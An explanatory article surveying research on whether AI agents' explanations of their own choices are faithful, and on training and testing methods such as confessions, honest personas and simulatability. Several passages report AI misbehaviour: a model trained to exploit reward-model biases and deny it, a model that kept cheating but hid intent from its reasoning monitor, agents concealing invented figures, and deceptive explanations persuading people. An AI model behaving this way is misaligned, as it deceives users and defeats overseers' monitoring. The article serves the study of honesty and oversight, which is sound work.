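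Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Under the constitution, Claude should not "lie about itself or its reasoning", and the reasoning it writes before an answer should be "reflective of the true reasoning underlying Claude's behavior". Claude should also be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made.

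Both companies want their models to be open about uncertainty, so an agent that doesn't know why it chose A should say so. But a written rule helps more against concealment than against confabulation, because it can't give a model knowledge of its own reasons. OpenAI also acknowledges, in a sentence that KIberblick quotes, that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Rewarding a separate report after the task

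Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. This can discourage honesty, because an agent that gets a lower reward for admitting it took a shortcut learns not to mention it.

Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove this incentive in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After GPT-5 Thinking finished a task, they asked it to write a confession in which it listed its instructions, assessed whether it had followed each one, and reported any doubts. Another model scored the confession for honesty alone. This score did not affect the reward for the task, so the model could admit to cheating without lowering that reward. A confession from the flight agent might read: "I told the user that A was the cheapest flight before noon. I had not compared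 the prices."

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. This is a percentage of all cases, including any in which the model followed its instructions. If it broke them in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22 per cent of the breaches. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so part of the benefit probably came from simply asking for them. Asking routinely matters for the agent that planned to "be transparent only if asked" about invented figures, because it would be asked after every task.

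A confession mainly covers whether the agent did what it should have, which is easier to grade than its reasons. If the flight agent chose A because it was first in the list, the agent and the grader may both be unaware of that.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the same weights produce the work and the report, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an "honest persona" into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software can switch on and off. The ordinary model answers with the adapter off. The software then switches the adapter on, the persona reviews the answer and passes or fails it, and the software deletes the review from the conversation. Developers can therefore make the persona as suspicious as they like without changing how the agent works.

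The training examples came from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It received the studied model's answers to the same task under two prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged misbehaviour, and wrote the review that an honest persona should give.

Dietz and colleagues tested the persona on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Anthropic's researchers had designed as a challenge for auditors. The model exploits a set of invented biases in the system that scores its answers. It was also trained to deny this, and never admitted it when asked directly. The persona flagged 96.6 per cent of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3 per cent of the clean ones. It often named the bias too, which comes close to answering "Why did you do that?" In one review, it explained that "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations".

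An ordinary Llama model with no information about the biases flagged 46.1 per cent of the bad answers, which means many of those answers looked suspicious from the text alone. The researchers also tried two to four review prompts for each version and reported the best, which slightly inflates the results.

### Rewarding an explanation for mentioning what mattered

A counterfactual test can supply the reward directly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a question, then answers it again after the researchers insert a word or phrase. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says he wants to be helpful. When Jordan *secretly* stays late, the model might say he wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the secrecy.

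Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the decision and 0 if it did not, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it does not. The reward is

r = 1 if M = I, and r = 0 otherwise.

The model loses the reward if it leaves out something that mattered or mentions something that didn't. If it were rewarded only for mentioning influences, it would learn to mention everything.

For the flight agent, the change could be to move A from second place to first, with C as the other flight. In the invented tests, the agent chose A in 4 of 30 runs when C was first and A second, and in about 27 of 30 when A was at the top. If a trainer compares one run of each, the probability that exactly one of them ends with A is

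(27/30)(26/30) + (3/30)(4/30) ≈ 0.79.

Exchanging the airline names made no difference, since the agent chose A in 27 of 30 runs either way. Two single runs would still differ by chance with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. This gives the following average rewards:

| What the explanation does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Mentions that A was first in the list | 0.79 |
| Leaves out A's position | 0.21 |
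| Mentions the airline | 0.18 |
| Leaves out the airline | 0.82 |

The original answer, that A was the cheapest flight before noon, doesn't mention A's position in the list and would earn 0.21 in the test of list order. "I took the first flight that met your conditions" would earn 0.79. The reward is wrong in about a fifth of the comparisons, but the faithful explanation earns more on average over many of them. Cheah and colleagues reduced this noise by setting the temperature to zero when they prepared their data.

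They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and measured the correlation between I and M over a whole set of questions. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a set of questions not used in training. If half of the insertions matter and the model makes both kinds of error equally often, a correlation of 0.664 means the model is right about 83 per cent of the time.

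The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which they trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between the answers and the truth rose above 0.66. But the same models still seldom mentioned the insertion when asked to explain their decisions, so developers may also have to reward models for including such influences in their explanations.

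A model can exploit this reward. If nine in ten changes had no effect, an agent that never mentioned anything would earn 0.9 on average, so the training data needs enough changes that do affect the decision. Cheah and colleagues also checked whether their models had learned to write less or to copy the prompt, and found no sign of it. The agent could also earn the reward by no longer letting the change affect its decision, which users would welcome when the change is to the order of a list.

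### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Peter Hase and Christopher Potts, 2026) rewards a model's written reasoning when a second model can use it to predict correctly how the first would answer a changed version of the question. With models of up to 235 billion parameters, the training made a monitor 35 percentage points more accurate at detecting the influence of planted cues. For general changes to the question, predictions improved by only 2 points.

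The reward favors true explanations over false ones only if the two lead to different predictions about the changed question. Suppose the flight agent writes "A is the cheapest". If the trainer swaps the airline names of A and C, a reader who believes this explanation will predict that the agent chooses A again. It usually does, so the false explanation earns the reward. If the trainer instead moves C to the top and leaves the fares alone, the reader will still predict A, but the agent will seldom choose it, so the false explanation will seldom earn the reward.

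An earlier method gave the explanation a role in the agent's behaviour. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), Nicholas Roy, Junkyung Kim and Neil Rabinowitz at DeepMind trained agents in a simulated 3D world to send themselves messages about their situation and to act on them, so changing a message could change what an agent did next. A language model's reply to "Why?" comes after the action, so it plays no part in producing it.

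### Training models to describe their own computations

The methods above compare an explanation with the model's behaviour. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues compared some explanations with what happens inside the model. They used existing tools for studying networks to find what certain internal features represent, how the output changes when part of the model's activations is replaced, and which input words influenced an answer. They then trained models on tens of thousands of examples to describe these results. The trained models could answer new questions of the same kinds, and they generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was much more capable.

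Training a model to describe its behaviour also changes the model, so a developer who measures the behaviour first may end up with an accurate description of the previous version. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that the outcome can be better than expected.

They first recorded how Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained it to answer the question "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?", using the recorded behaviour as the correct answer throughout. At the same time, a second part of the training discouraged the model from drifting away from its original behaviour. Writing q for a question about the model's behaviour, e for the recorded answer, and λ for the weight on the second part, the training minimised

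average of −log p(e | q) + λ × (drift from the original behaviour).

The model's behaviour still drifted a little. When its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time, although it had been trained only on explanations of the old behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. It also appeared when models judged users' moral dilemmas (82 per cent) and, more weakly, when they decided whether to refuse requests from users who claimed different roles (63 per cent). Without the second part of the training, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

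When the researchers combined the explanation training with other training that made larger changes to the model's behaviour, its explanations also changed to match, without new examples. This is encouraging for developers, who constantly update their models and would otherwise have to repeat all the measurements. But the two kinds of training ran at the same time, so a developer who changes a model after its explanation training has ended should test the explanations again.

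### Whether the gains carry over to real agents

Most of these experiments used words or hints planted in short questions. The real influences on an agent include the order of a list, a tool's default setting, and a summary that left something out, and a developer can't train on every such influence.

Some of the evidence is discouraging. Cheah and colleagues found that Llama became slightly better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion after training on random insertions. Training on users' opinions did not make it better at disclosing the influence of random insertions, and neither kind of training helped with the other in Qwen. They can't explain the difference between the models. Hase and Potts found that training on cues that favoured an answer did not help with cues that argued against one.

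In other cases, the effects of training carried over further. Dietz and colleagues trained one version of their persona without any examples related to exploiting a scoring system, and it was still right 96 per cent of the time on a test about that. In the CHIVE study, training on yes-or-no questions also helped with planted hints that were not part of the training. A reviewer with a specific question to answer seems to generalise better than a model that has to work out what to mention. So a builder can ask the flight agent "Would you have chosen A if C had been first?" as well as "Why A?"

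### Learning a description without observing anything

A model might also learn that models like it tend to follow hints, and give that as its explanation whenever a hint appears. Its explanations would often be right even though they didn't depend on what happened in each case. This is part of the wider dispute about whether language models can introspect.

The results on introspective coupling are hard to explain in this way, since a model that had memorised a description of its old behaviour should have kept giving it. Guo and colleagues also copied the model's activations from one question into another, at many positions, and measured how far this shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model whose explanations did not follow its behaviour. So the explanation seems to depend on much of the same computation as the answer.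 Guo and colleagues claim only that the model's reports match its behaviour, not that it is aware of its own workings.

The honest persona is a less clear case. The model had learned about the invented biases during its earlier training, so the persona might recognise a typical result of a bias without observing that the bias caused this answer. One version of the adapter left the activations from the original answer untouched, so the persona had access to what the model had computed. If the persona relied on observing those activations, this version should have done best. Instead, its overall accuracy was 85 to 87 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the version that processed the answer again with the adapter on. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the adapter may learn to amplify signs of misbehaviour when the answer is processed again.

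A learned description of an agent's habits can be good enough for a user. If an agent has learned "I tend to take the first suitable flight", telling the user this helps them instruct it, even if the agent observed nothing of its own decision-making during this booking. The description is wrong when the choice had an unusual cause, such as a booking site that returned only three results that day. Only the log would show that cause.

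### More convincing false explanations

Training on explanations could also make the false ones harder to detect. If a grader scores a confession by reading it and can't tell whether it is true, the model may learn to write what the grader finds believable. The explanations from the CHIVE training, for example, misled strong models.

Penalties are particularly risky. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. Training with confessions instead rewards the model for admitting misbehaviour and leaves its task reward unchanged. If a developer later used the confessions to punish that misbehaviour, the model would again have a reason to stay silent.

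A reward based on re-runs is harder to earn with a false explanation, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing. But it checks only the factor that the trainer changed. The flight agent could say "A was first in the list and was the cheapest flight before noon". This mentions the position, so it earns the full reward in the test of list order, even though the claim about price is false. The true claim might even make the false one more believable. Software would have to check the price separately against the search results, as it would for an agent without this training.

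An agent that says "I don't know why" also gets the same reward as one that confidently leaves the factor out, because neither mentions it. A developer could instead give "I don't know" a fixed reward between 0 and 1, so that the agent does best by naming a cause only when it is sure enough. The fixed reward must not be too high. In the flight example, an agent that knew exactly how list order affected it would get only 0.79 on average for saying so, so a fixed reward of 0.85 would teach it to claim ignorance.

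## Measuring whether answers match the agent's behaviour

A counterfactual test checks one explanation of one choice. Someone who has trained an agent to explain itself, or who is choosing between two agents, also needs to know how good an agent's explanations usually are. One way to find out is to test whether reading them makes an observer better at predicting what the agent would do in related cases. Simulatability is how well an explanation lets an observer make these predictions.

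If an agent says "I took the first flight that met your conditions", a reader should be able to predict which flight it will book from a new list. Hase and Potts used this kind of prediction as a training reward, but it also works as a test.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim set out the idea in 2017 as a way to evaluate explanations of machine-learning systems. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) tested which kinds of explanation helped people predict a model. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. They measured only how well readers predicted with the explanation in front of them, which leaves open whether the readers would have done just as well without it. A two-stage test settles that:

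1. The observer sees the original case, the agent's choice and a related case, and predicts what the agent will choose in the related case.
2. The observer predicts again, this time with the agent's explanation of its original choice.

The difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped. The related case has to be close to the original. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer could predict the answer only by knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation didn't need to include.

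### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for self-explanations. The researchers gave 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or which group of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The models explained each answer. For most questions, the researchers then found a real case in the same data that differed in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs. Five models acted as the observers.

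One pair of cases shows how an explanation can help observers predict a model's answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in a junior sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had only just joined, while Sonnet's emphasized that her pay was low and her position junior for her age and education. In the related case, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when given its own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

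An observer who is already right most of the time has little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the normalised gain is 0.30, meaning the explanations reduced the observers' errors by 30 per cent. A value of zero means the explanations made no difference, and a negative value means observers did better without them.

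Explanations from all 18 models helped, with normalised gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
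| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models gave the worst explanations of their own behaviour, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend with size. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain. Letting models reason for longer made little difference.

The last column shows how often all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. This happened in roughly 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some of those predictions would probably have been wrong even without the explanation.

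GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation in a car dilemma. Going straight would kill four men inside the car, and swerving would kill four women crossing on a red signal. The model chose to go straight, explaining that "maintaining the current trajectory (when braking is unavailable) is generally preferred over swerving". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Nothing else had changed, which suggests that gender influenced the choice. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and reversed its choice in the same way.

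Low stated confidence gave some warning of a poor explanation. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 16.8 points when its stated confidence was high and by 2.9 points when it was low. The pattern held on the whole for the other commercial models, even though stated confidence was a poor guide to whether answers were correct.

### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible argument for the original answer might help an observer, whoever wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The other models' explanations achieved a normalised gain of 28 to 33 per cent, about nine-tenths of the benefit of the models' own.

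Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access. But the models wrote some explanations before their answers, so those explanations could have influenced the answers. As in other studies of self-report, the models may also have been describing only their general habits. Because the difference is small, a builder who uses a separate explainer may lose little on questions like these.

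*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a larger advantage. It trains a separate "observer" role into Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about what the model did or will do. The role shares the model's weights and activations. It scored 0.907 on average at detecting behaviour such as sycophancy and cheating, where guessing would score 0.5. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same material, scored 0.684 and 0.647. But an outside model without this training scored 0.828, so the training seems to have suited the two larger models badly. Comparing the observer with them therefore probably overstates the benefit of privileged access.

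### Why these results look better than CHIVE's

In the CHIVE study, by contrast, a model's explanations of its own odd behaviour did not help other models predict what it would do. Both results can be right because the tests differ in several ways.

Mayne and colleagues chose tasks that are unusually easy to explain. Except in the car dilemmas, each case has 8 to 13 features and the prompt asked the model to list the most important ones, so an explanation can cover nearly everything that might change. In a conversation or an agent's run, the cause could be any of thousands of details, such as the name of a parameter in a script. Even within the study, the normalised gain fell from 42.8 per cent for diabetes to 6.0 per cent for the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4 per cent). The researchers also tested written questions about social stereotypes,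 where the gain was 9.4 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35 per cent for each in the main test.

Mayne and colleagues also used ordinary cases, whereas Karvonen and colleagues searched for behaviour that an investigator found unexpected. A model probably judges heart disease, and explains its judgements, much as medical texts recommend, so the two are likely to match. When the behaviour is odd, a sensible-sounding explanation is more likely to be wrong. Users probably ask "Why did you do that?" most often when something has surprised them, so the CHIVE result is the better guide to those questions.

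The two strongest observers gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 to 12. Without explanations, all five expected the model's answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases, and explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent. An explanation can therefore help just by making observers more likely to predict the same answer again. This may be why other models' explanations worked nearly as well as the model's own.

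### Human observers

Explanations may help people much less than they help models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. Accuracy was 61.4 per cent without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4 per cent with it, a normalised gain of about 5 per cent. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

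Some of that confidence may have come from considering the question a second time. But a large rise in confidence with almost no rise in accuracy is a problem, because a user who is wrongly sure what an agent will do is less likely to check. One volunteer's notes show how this can happen. The volunteer had predicted the model's answer correctly without an explanation, but after reading one that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Explanations helped more when they stated a rule that volunteers could apply directly to the new question.

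Hong and Roth also used two language models as observers. Averaged over the models being predicted, explanations raised the stronger observer's accuracy by about 15 points and the weaker one's by about 31. These figures aren't fully comparable with the human ones, because the model observers could apparently decline to predict, and explanations may have made them decline less often. On questions that people also answered, a model observer agreed with the human predictions only about 60 per cent of the time, which is not much better than chance for yes-or-no questions. A test with model observers therefore can't replace a test with users.

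### Which kinds of explanation help most

The form of the explanation also makes a big difference. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave three small models 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to the second question, with or without an explanation of its answer to the first. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added to the share of exactly correct predictions, as a range across the three models.

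| Type of explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation the model wrote after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word in the passage | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The researchers found the influential words and sentences by altering parts of the passage and seeing how the answer changed. Quoting the sentence helped much more than a language model's fluent rewording of the evidence. This is another reason to show the flight user the log entry itself.

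The task may explain much of the step-by-step reasoning's lead. Both questions were about the same passage, so reasoning about one could contain facts that answered the other. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. Around three-quarters of the gain therefore had little to do with how Llama in particular worked.

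Mayne and colleagues found the opposite in the Qwen 3 family, where the explanation written for the user was more helpful than the reasoning. The reasoning was about five times as long, which may have made the important points harder to find. The researchers had also asked for the main factors only in the explanation. A builder should test both the reasoning and the explanation on the agent's own tasks.

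### When a model observer ignores the explanation

A model observer can also predict well by doing the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict how programs would sort texts into categories, such as the emotion in a comment or the profession in a biography. Half of the test items were ones that the program had sorted wrongly, so an observer that always gave the correct category would score 50 per cent.

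On several data sets, observers scored above 70 per cent when they knew only the task and the names of the categories. To do this, they must have matched at least 40 per cent of the program's mistakes with no information about it, perhaps because the same texts confused them too. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. Poché and colleagues suggest that the observers relied mostly on prior knowledge of the task, but do not claim that the observers ignored the explanations. The study tested only observer models with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger observers might behave differently.

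It is unclear whether a better prompt can prevent this. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts warned their observer that predicting the correct answer every time would not work. But when Poché and colleagues told observers to imitate the program, their scores generally fell.

Hiding the category names creates a different problem. An observer that sees only "Class 0" can work out what it means from an explanation that contains the word "surgeon". Poché and colleagues tried "explanations" that only named the chosen category, and these beat every genuine explanation of the same type, although they contained nothing about how the program worked.

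The two-stage test gives an observer no credit for predictions it could have made without the explanation. A gain near zero is still ambiguous, because the explanation may have been useless or the observer may have ignored it. A large gain is also ambiguous if the explanation contains information that the observer should have had from the start.

### The case against existing tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that most existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. Their target is tests that remove or change part of the input and see whether the output changes. These rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, and each is doubtful for language models:

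- **Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.** But one model can give different answers, and different explanations, to an identical prompt.
- **A model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning is similar.** But removing a comma can change a language model's answer.
- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.** But a model may rely on what it learned in training, and keep naming a sentiment after the tester has removed every word that expressed one.

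The first two points are good reasons to run each case many times and to compare each edit with a harmless one, but not to give up testing. The third objection is weaker. If the answer stays the same without the words that supposedly decided it, the explanation is faulty, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

They leave simulatability out of their argument, but some of the argument applies to it too. Mayne and colleagues avoid unnatural inputs by using real cases, but a single answer to each case can't separate the model's usual behaviour from chance. A single answer also makes it impossible to score honest uncertainty. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily", and the only way to check that is to repeat the question many times and see whether the choice varies.

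### Adapting the test to a long agent run

None of these studies scores predictions of the next action in a long agent run, but a builder could adapt the test. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* is a useful starting point. Its observer role can answer questions at any point in a conversation. In one part of training, the observer estimates how likely a behaviour is after a specific change to the prompt, and its reward depends on how often the behaviour occurs in repeated samples.

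For the flight agent, the procedure could be:

1. **Choose a decision point.** This should be a step where the agent had real alternatives, such as the moment after it received the search results. The tester restores the exact prompt from the log.
2. **Collect the explanation.** The agent explains its original choice before anyone creates the new cases, so that it can't fit its answer to them.
3. **Vary the situation.** The tester uses real search results where possible, and changes one or two things at a time, such as the order of the list or a fare.
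4. **Measure the behaviour.** The agent makes the choice 30 times in each new case, with payment switched off.
5. **Collect predictions.** One copy of the observer estimates the probability of each possible action without the explanation, and a fresh copy does so with it. Both see the user's request and the search results.
6. **Score the predictions.** The score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the measured rate.

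The observer should predict only the agent's next action, because every later step would add its own randomness. A language-model agent can do almost anything, so the tester should also sort its actions into a few groups, such as "book the first suitable flight", "book another flight", "open more results" and "ask the user".

Suppose that a new list has an expensive suitable flight at the top and a cheaper one further down, and that the agent books the top one in 27 of 30 runs, a rate of 0.9. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

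| What the observer reads | Predicted probability of the top flight | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| "I chose the cheapest flight before noon." | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| "I took the first flight that met your conditions." | 0.95 | 0.0025 |

The false explanation is worse than none, because it triples the observer's error. The formula for normalised gain still works if squared error replaces the share of wrong predictions:

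(error without − error with) / error without.

This gives about 0.98 for the true explanation and about −2.1 for the false one. The scoring also works when the agent says it had no reason to prefer either flight. An observer who believes this will predict 0.5, and we can use the 30 runs to check whether the agent's claim is true.

The tester needs cases in which likely rival explanations lead to different predictions, as with the reward that Hase and Potts used. It also helps to include many cases where the agent chooses badly, as Poché and colleagues recommend, because an observer can often predict a good choice without knowing anything about the agent.

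Comparing the agent's explanation with two substitutes makes the results easier to interpret. The first substitute only repeats the user's conditions: "I booked a flight that lands before noon and costs at most €250." If this raises the score as much as the agent's explanation does, the agent has told the observer nothing new. The second is written by a separate model that has read the log but not the agent's explanation. If it raises the score as much, asking the agent's own model doesn't improve accuracy.

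An agent may explain some kinds of decisions better than others. It might accurately describe how it picks a flight but not why it paid without asking. The tester should score each kind separately, and also separate randomly picked decisions from those that users complained about. Scores for the random decisions show how well the agent explains its ordinary behaviour. The complaints are likely to involve odder behaviour, where the CHIVE results suggest that the agent's explanations will help less. For both groups, the tester should also report how often an explanation made predictions worse, because the average can be good even when some explanations are like the one GPT-5.2 gave for not swerving.

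## Measuring whether the exchange helps the user

Someone who questions an agent usually has a decision to make, such as whether to keep a flight or how to instruct the agent next time. An answer can match the agent's behaviour and still not help with that decision, perhaps because the user already knew the information or accepts it without checking. So a builder also has to test whether people who can question the agent make better decisions than people who can't.

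### Why satisfaction and trust are not enough

The easiest test is to ask users whether they found the agent's answers helpful. Their opinion matters because people will not use a tool they dislike, but answers that sound helpful don't always lead to better results. In the family-afternoon study, for example, people preferred free conversation to templates but scored about the same with both.

Ratings can also favour the wrong explanations. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 people to judge whether an AI had answered difficult science and maths problems correctly. Half of the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves. Each of five groups saw something different alongside the answers:

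| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |

The last column shows how often people said that the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said this most often about the one-sided argument, which a different model had written afterwards. The people who saw that argument also accepted the most wrong answers.

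Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy as those arguments (60.4 per cent), because people accepted more correct answers without accepting more wrong ones. Each group also had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

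Trust differs from both satisfaction and reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to give a system the benefit of the doubt, and reliance as whether people depend on it. It adds that people may also rely on a system to avoid responsibility for a decision. More trust is good only if the agent deserves it, so a rise in trust can't show that a user is better off.

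### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's good choices and rejecting its bad ones. Measuring it takes two numbers: A, the share of good choices that users accept, and B, the share of bad choices that they accept. If g is the share of the agent's choices that are good, users decide correctly in

D = g·A + (1 − g)(1 − B)

of cases. An explanation that only persuades will raise A and B together. If both rise by d, the change in D is

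g·d − (1 − g)·d = (2g − 1)·d.

Suppose an explanation makes users more willing to accept all of the agent's choices, good and bad alike. If half of the choices are bad, this doesn't change how often users decide correctly. If 90 per cent are good, a 10-point rise in acceptance would increase correct decisions by 8 percentage points. The explanation would look useful even though it made users worse at catching mistakes. Anyone testing explanations should therefore report acceptance rates for good and bad choices separately.

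Some choices are hard to call good or bad. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Flight A met both of the user's conditions but cost €35 more than C. A tester has to decide in advance whether such a choice counts as bad, for instance by setting a limit on how much the agent may overpay.

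### What earlier experiments found

Giving a reason can make people more likely to agree to a request, even if the reason adds no information. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go first at a photocopier. When the request was for five copies, 60 per cent of people agreed if they heard no reason, and 93 per cent agreed if the person added "because I have to make copies". With a real reason (being in a rush), 94 per cent agreed. When the request was for 20 copies, the empty reason had no effect.

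Later experiments with AI advice found something similar. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) showed that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. That year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for instance by having them decide first. These designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most, so a builder who chose by user satisfaction would have picked a less effective design.

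### Well-written explanations from language models

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) tested explanations that language models gave for a program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Explanations of this kind had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for qualities such as clarity and plausibility. The judges in the test were also language models, and they made 2,730 judgments across five tasks, such as estimating how far off a forecast was.

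The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. In one experiment, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the matching explanation and 3.90 with one written for a different week. These differences are small, and the evidence that the mismatched explanation raised confidence is borderline (p = 0.051). The last task gave clearer evidence that explanations can mislead. After the researchers corrupted the data behind some forecasts, judges recognised 30 per cent of those forecasts as unreliable when they had no explanation, but only 15 per cent when they had one. The explanations had described the corrupted figures as if they made sense.

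Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found broadly similar behavior in an experiment published the same month, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People who saw neutral explanations followed the predictions more often than people who saw none, and much of the increase with explanations came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. The extreme style slowed people down and seemed to make them less willing to follow the prediction than the neutral style did.

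Explanations can do more harm when a model argues for something false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people rated how much they believed true and false news headlines before and after GPT-3 commented on them. To produce false explanations, the researchers had GPT-3 complete phrases such as "This is false because…" about true headlines. These explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. Current models write far better arguments than GPT-3, which is now very old.

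Some explanations help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. When people saw a model's explanation with its answer, they agreed with 89.2 per cent of its correct answers, up from 62.5 per cent with the answer alone. They also recovered from 47.5 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 27.5 per cent.

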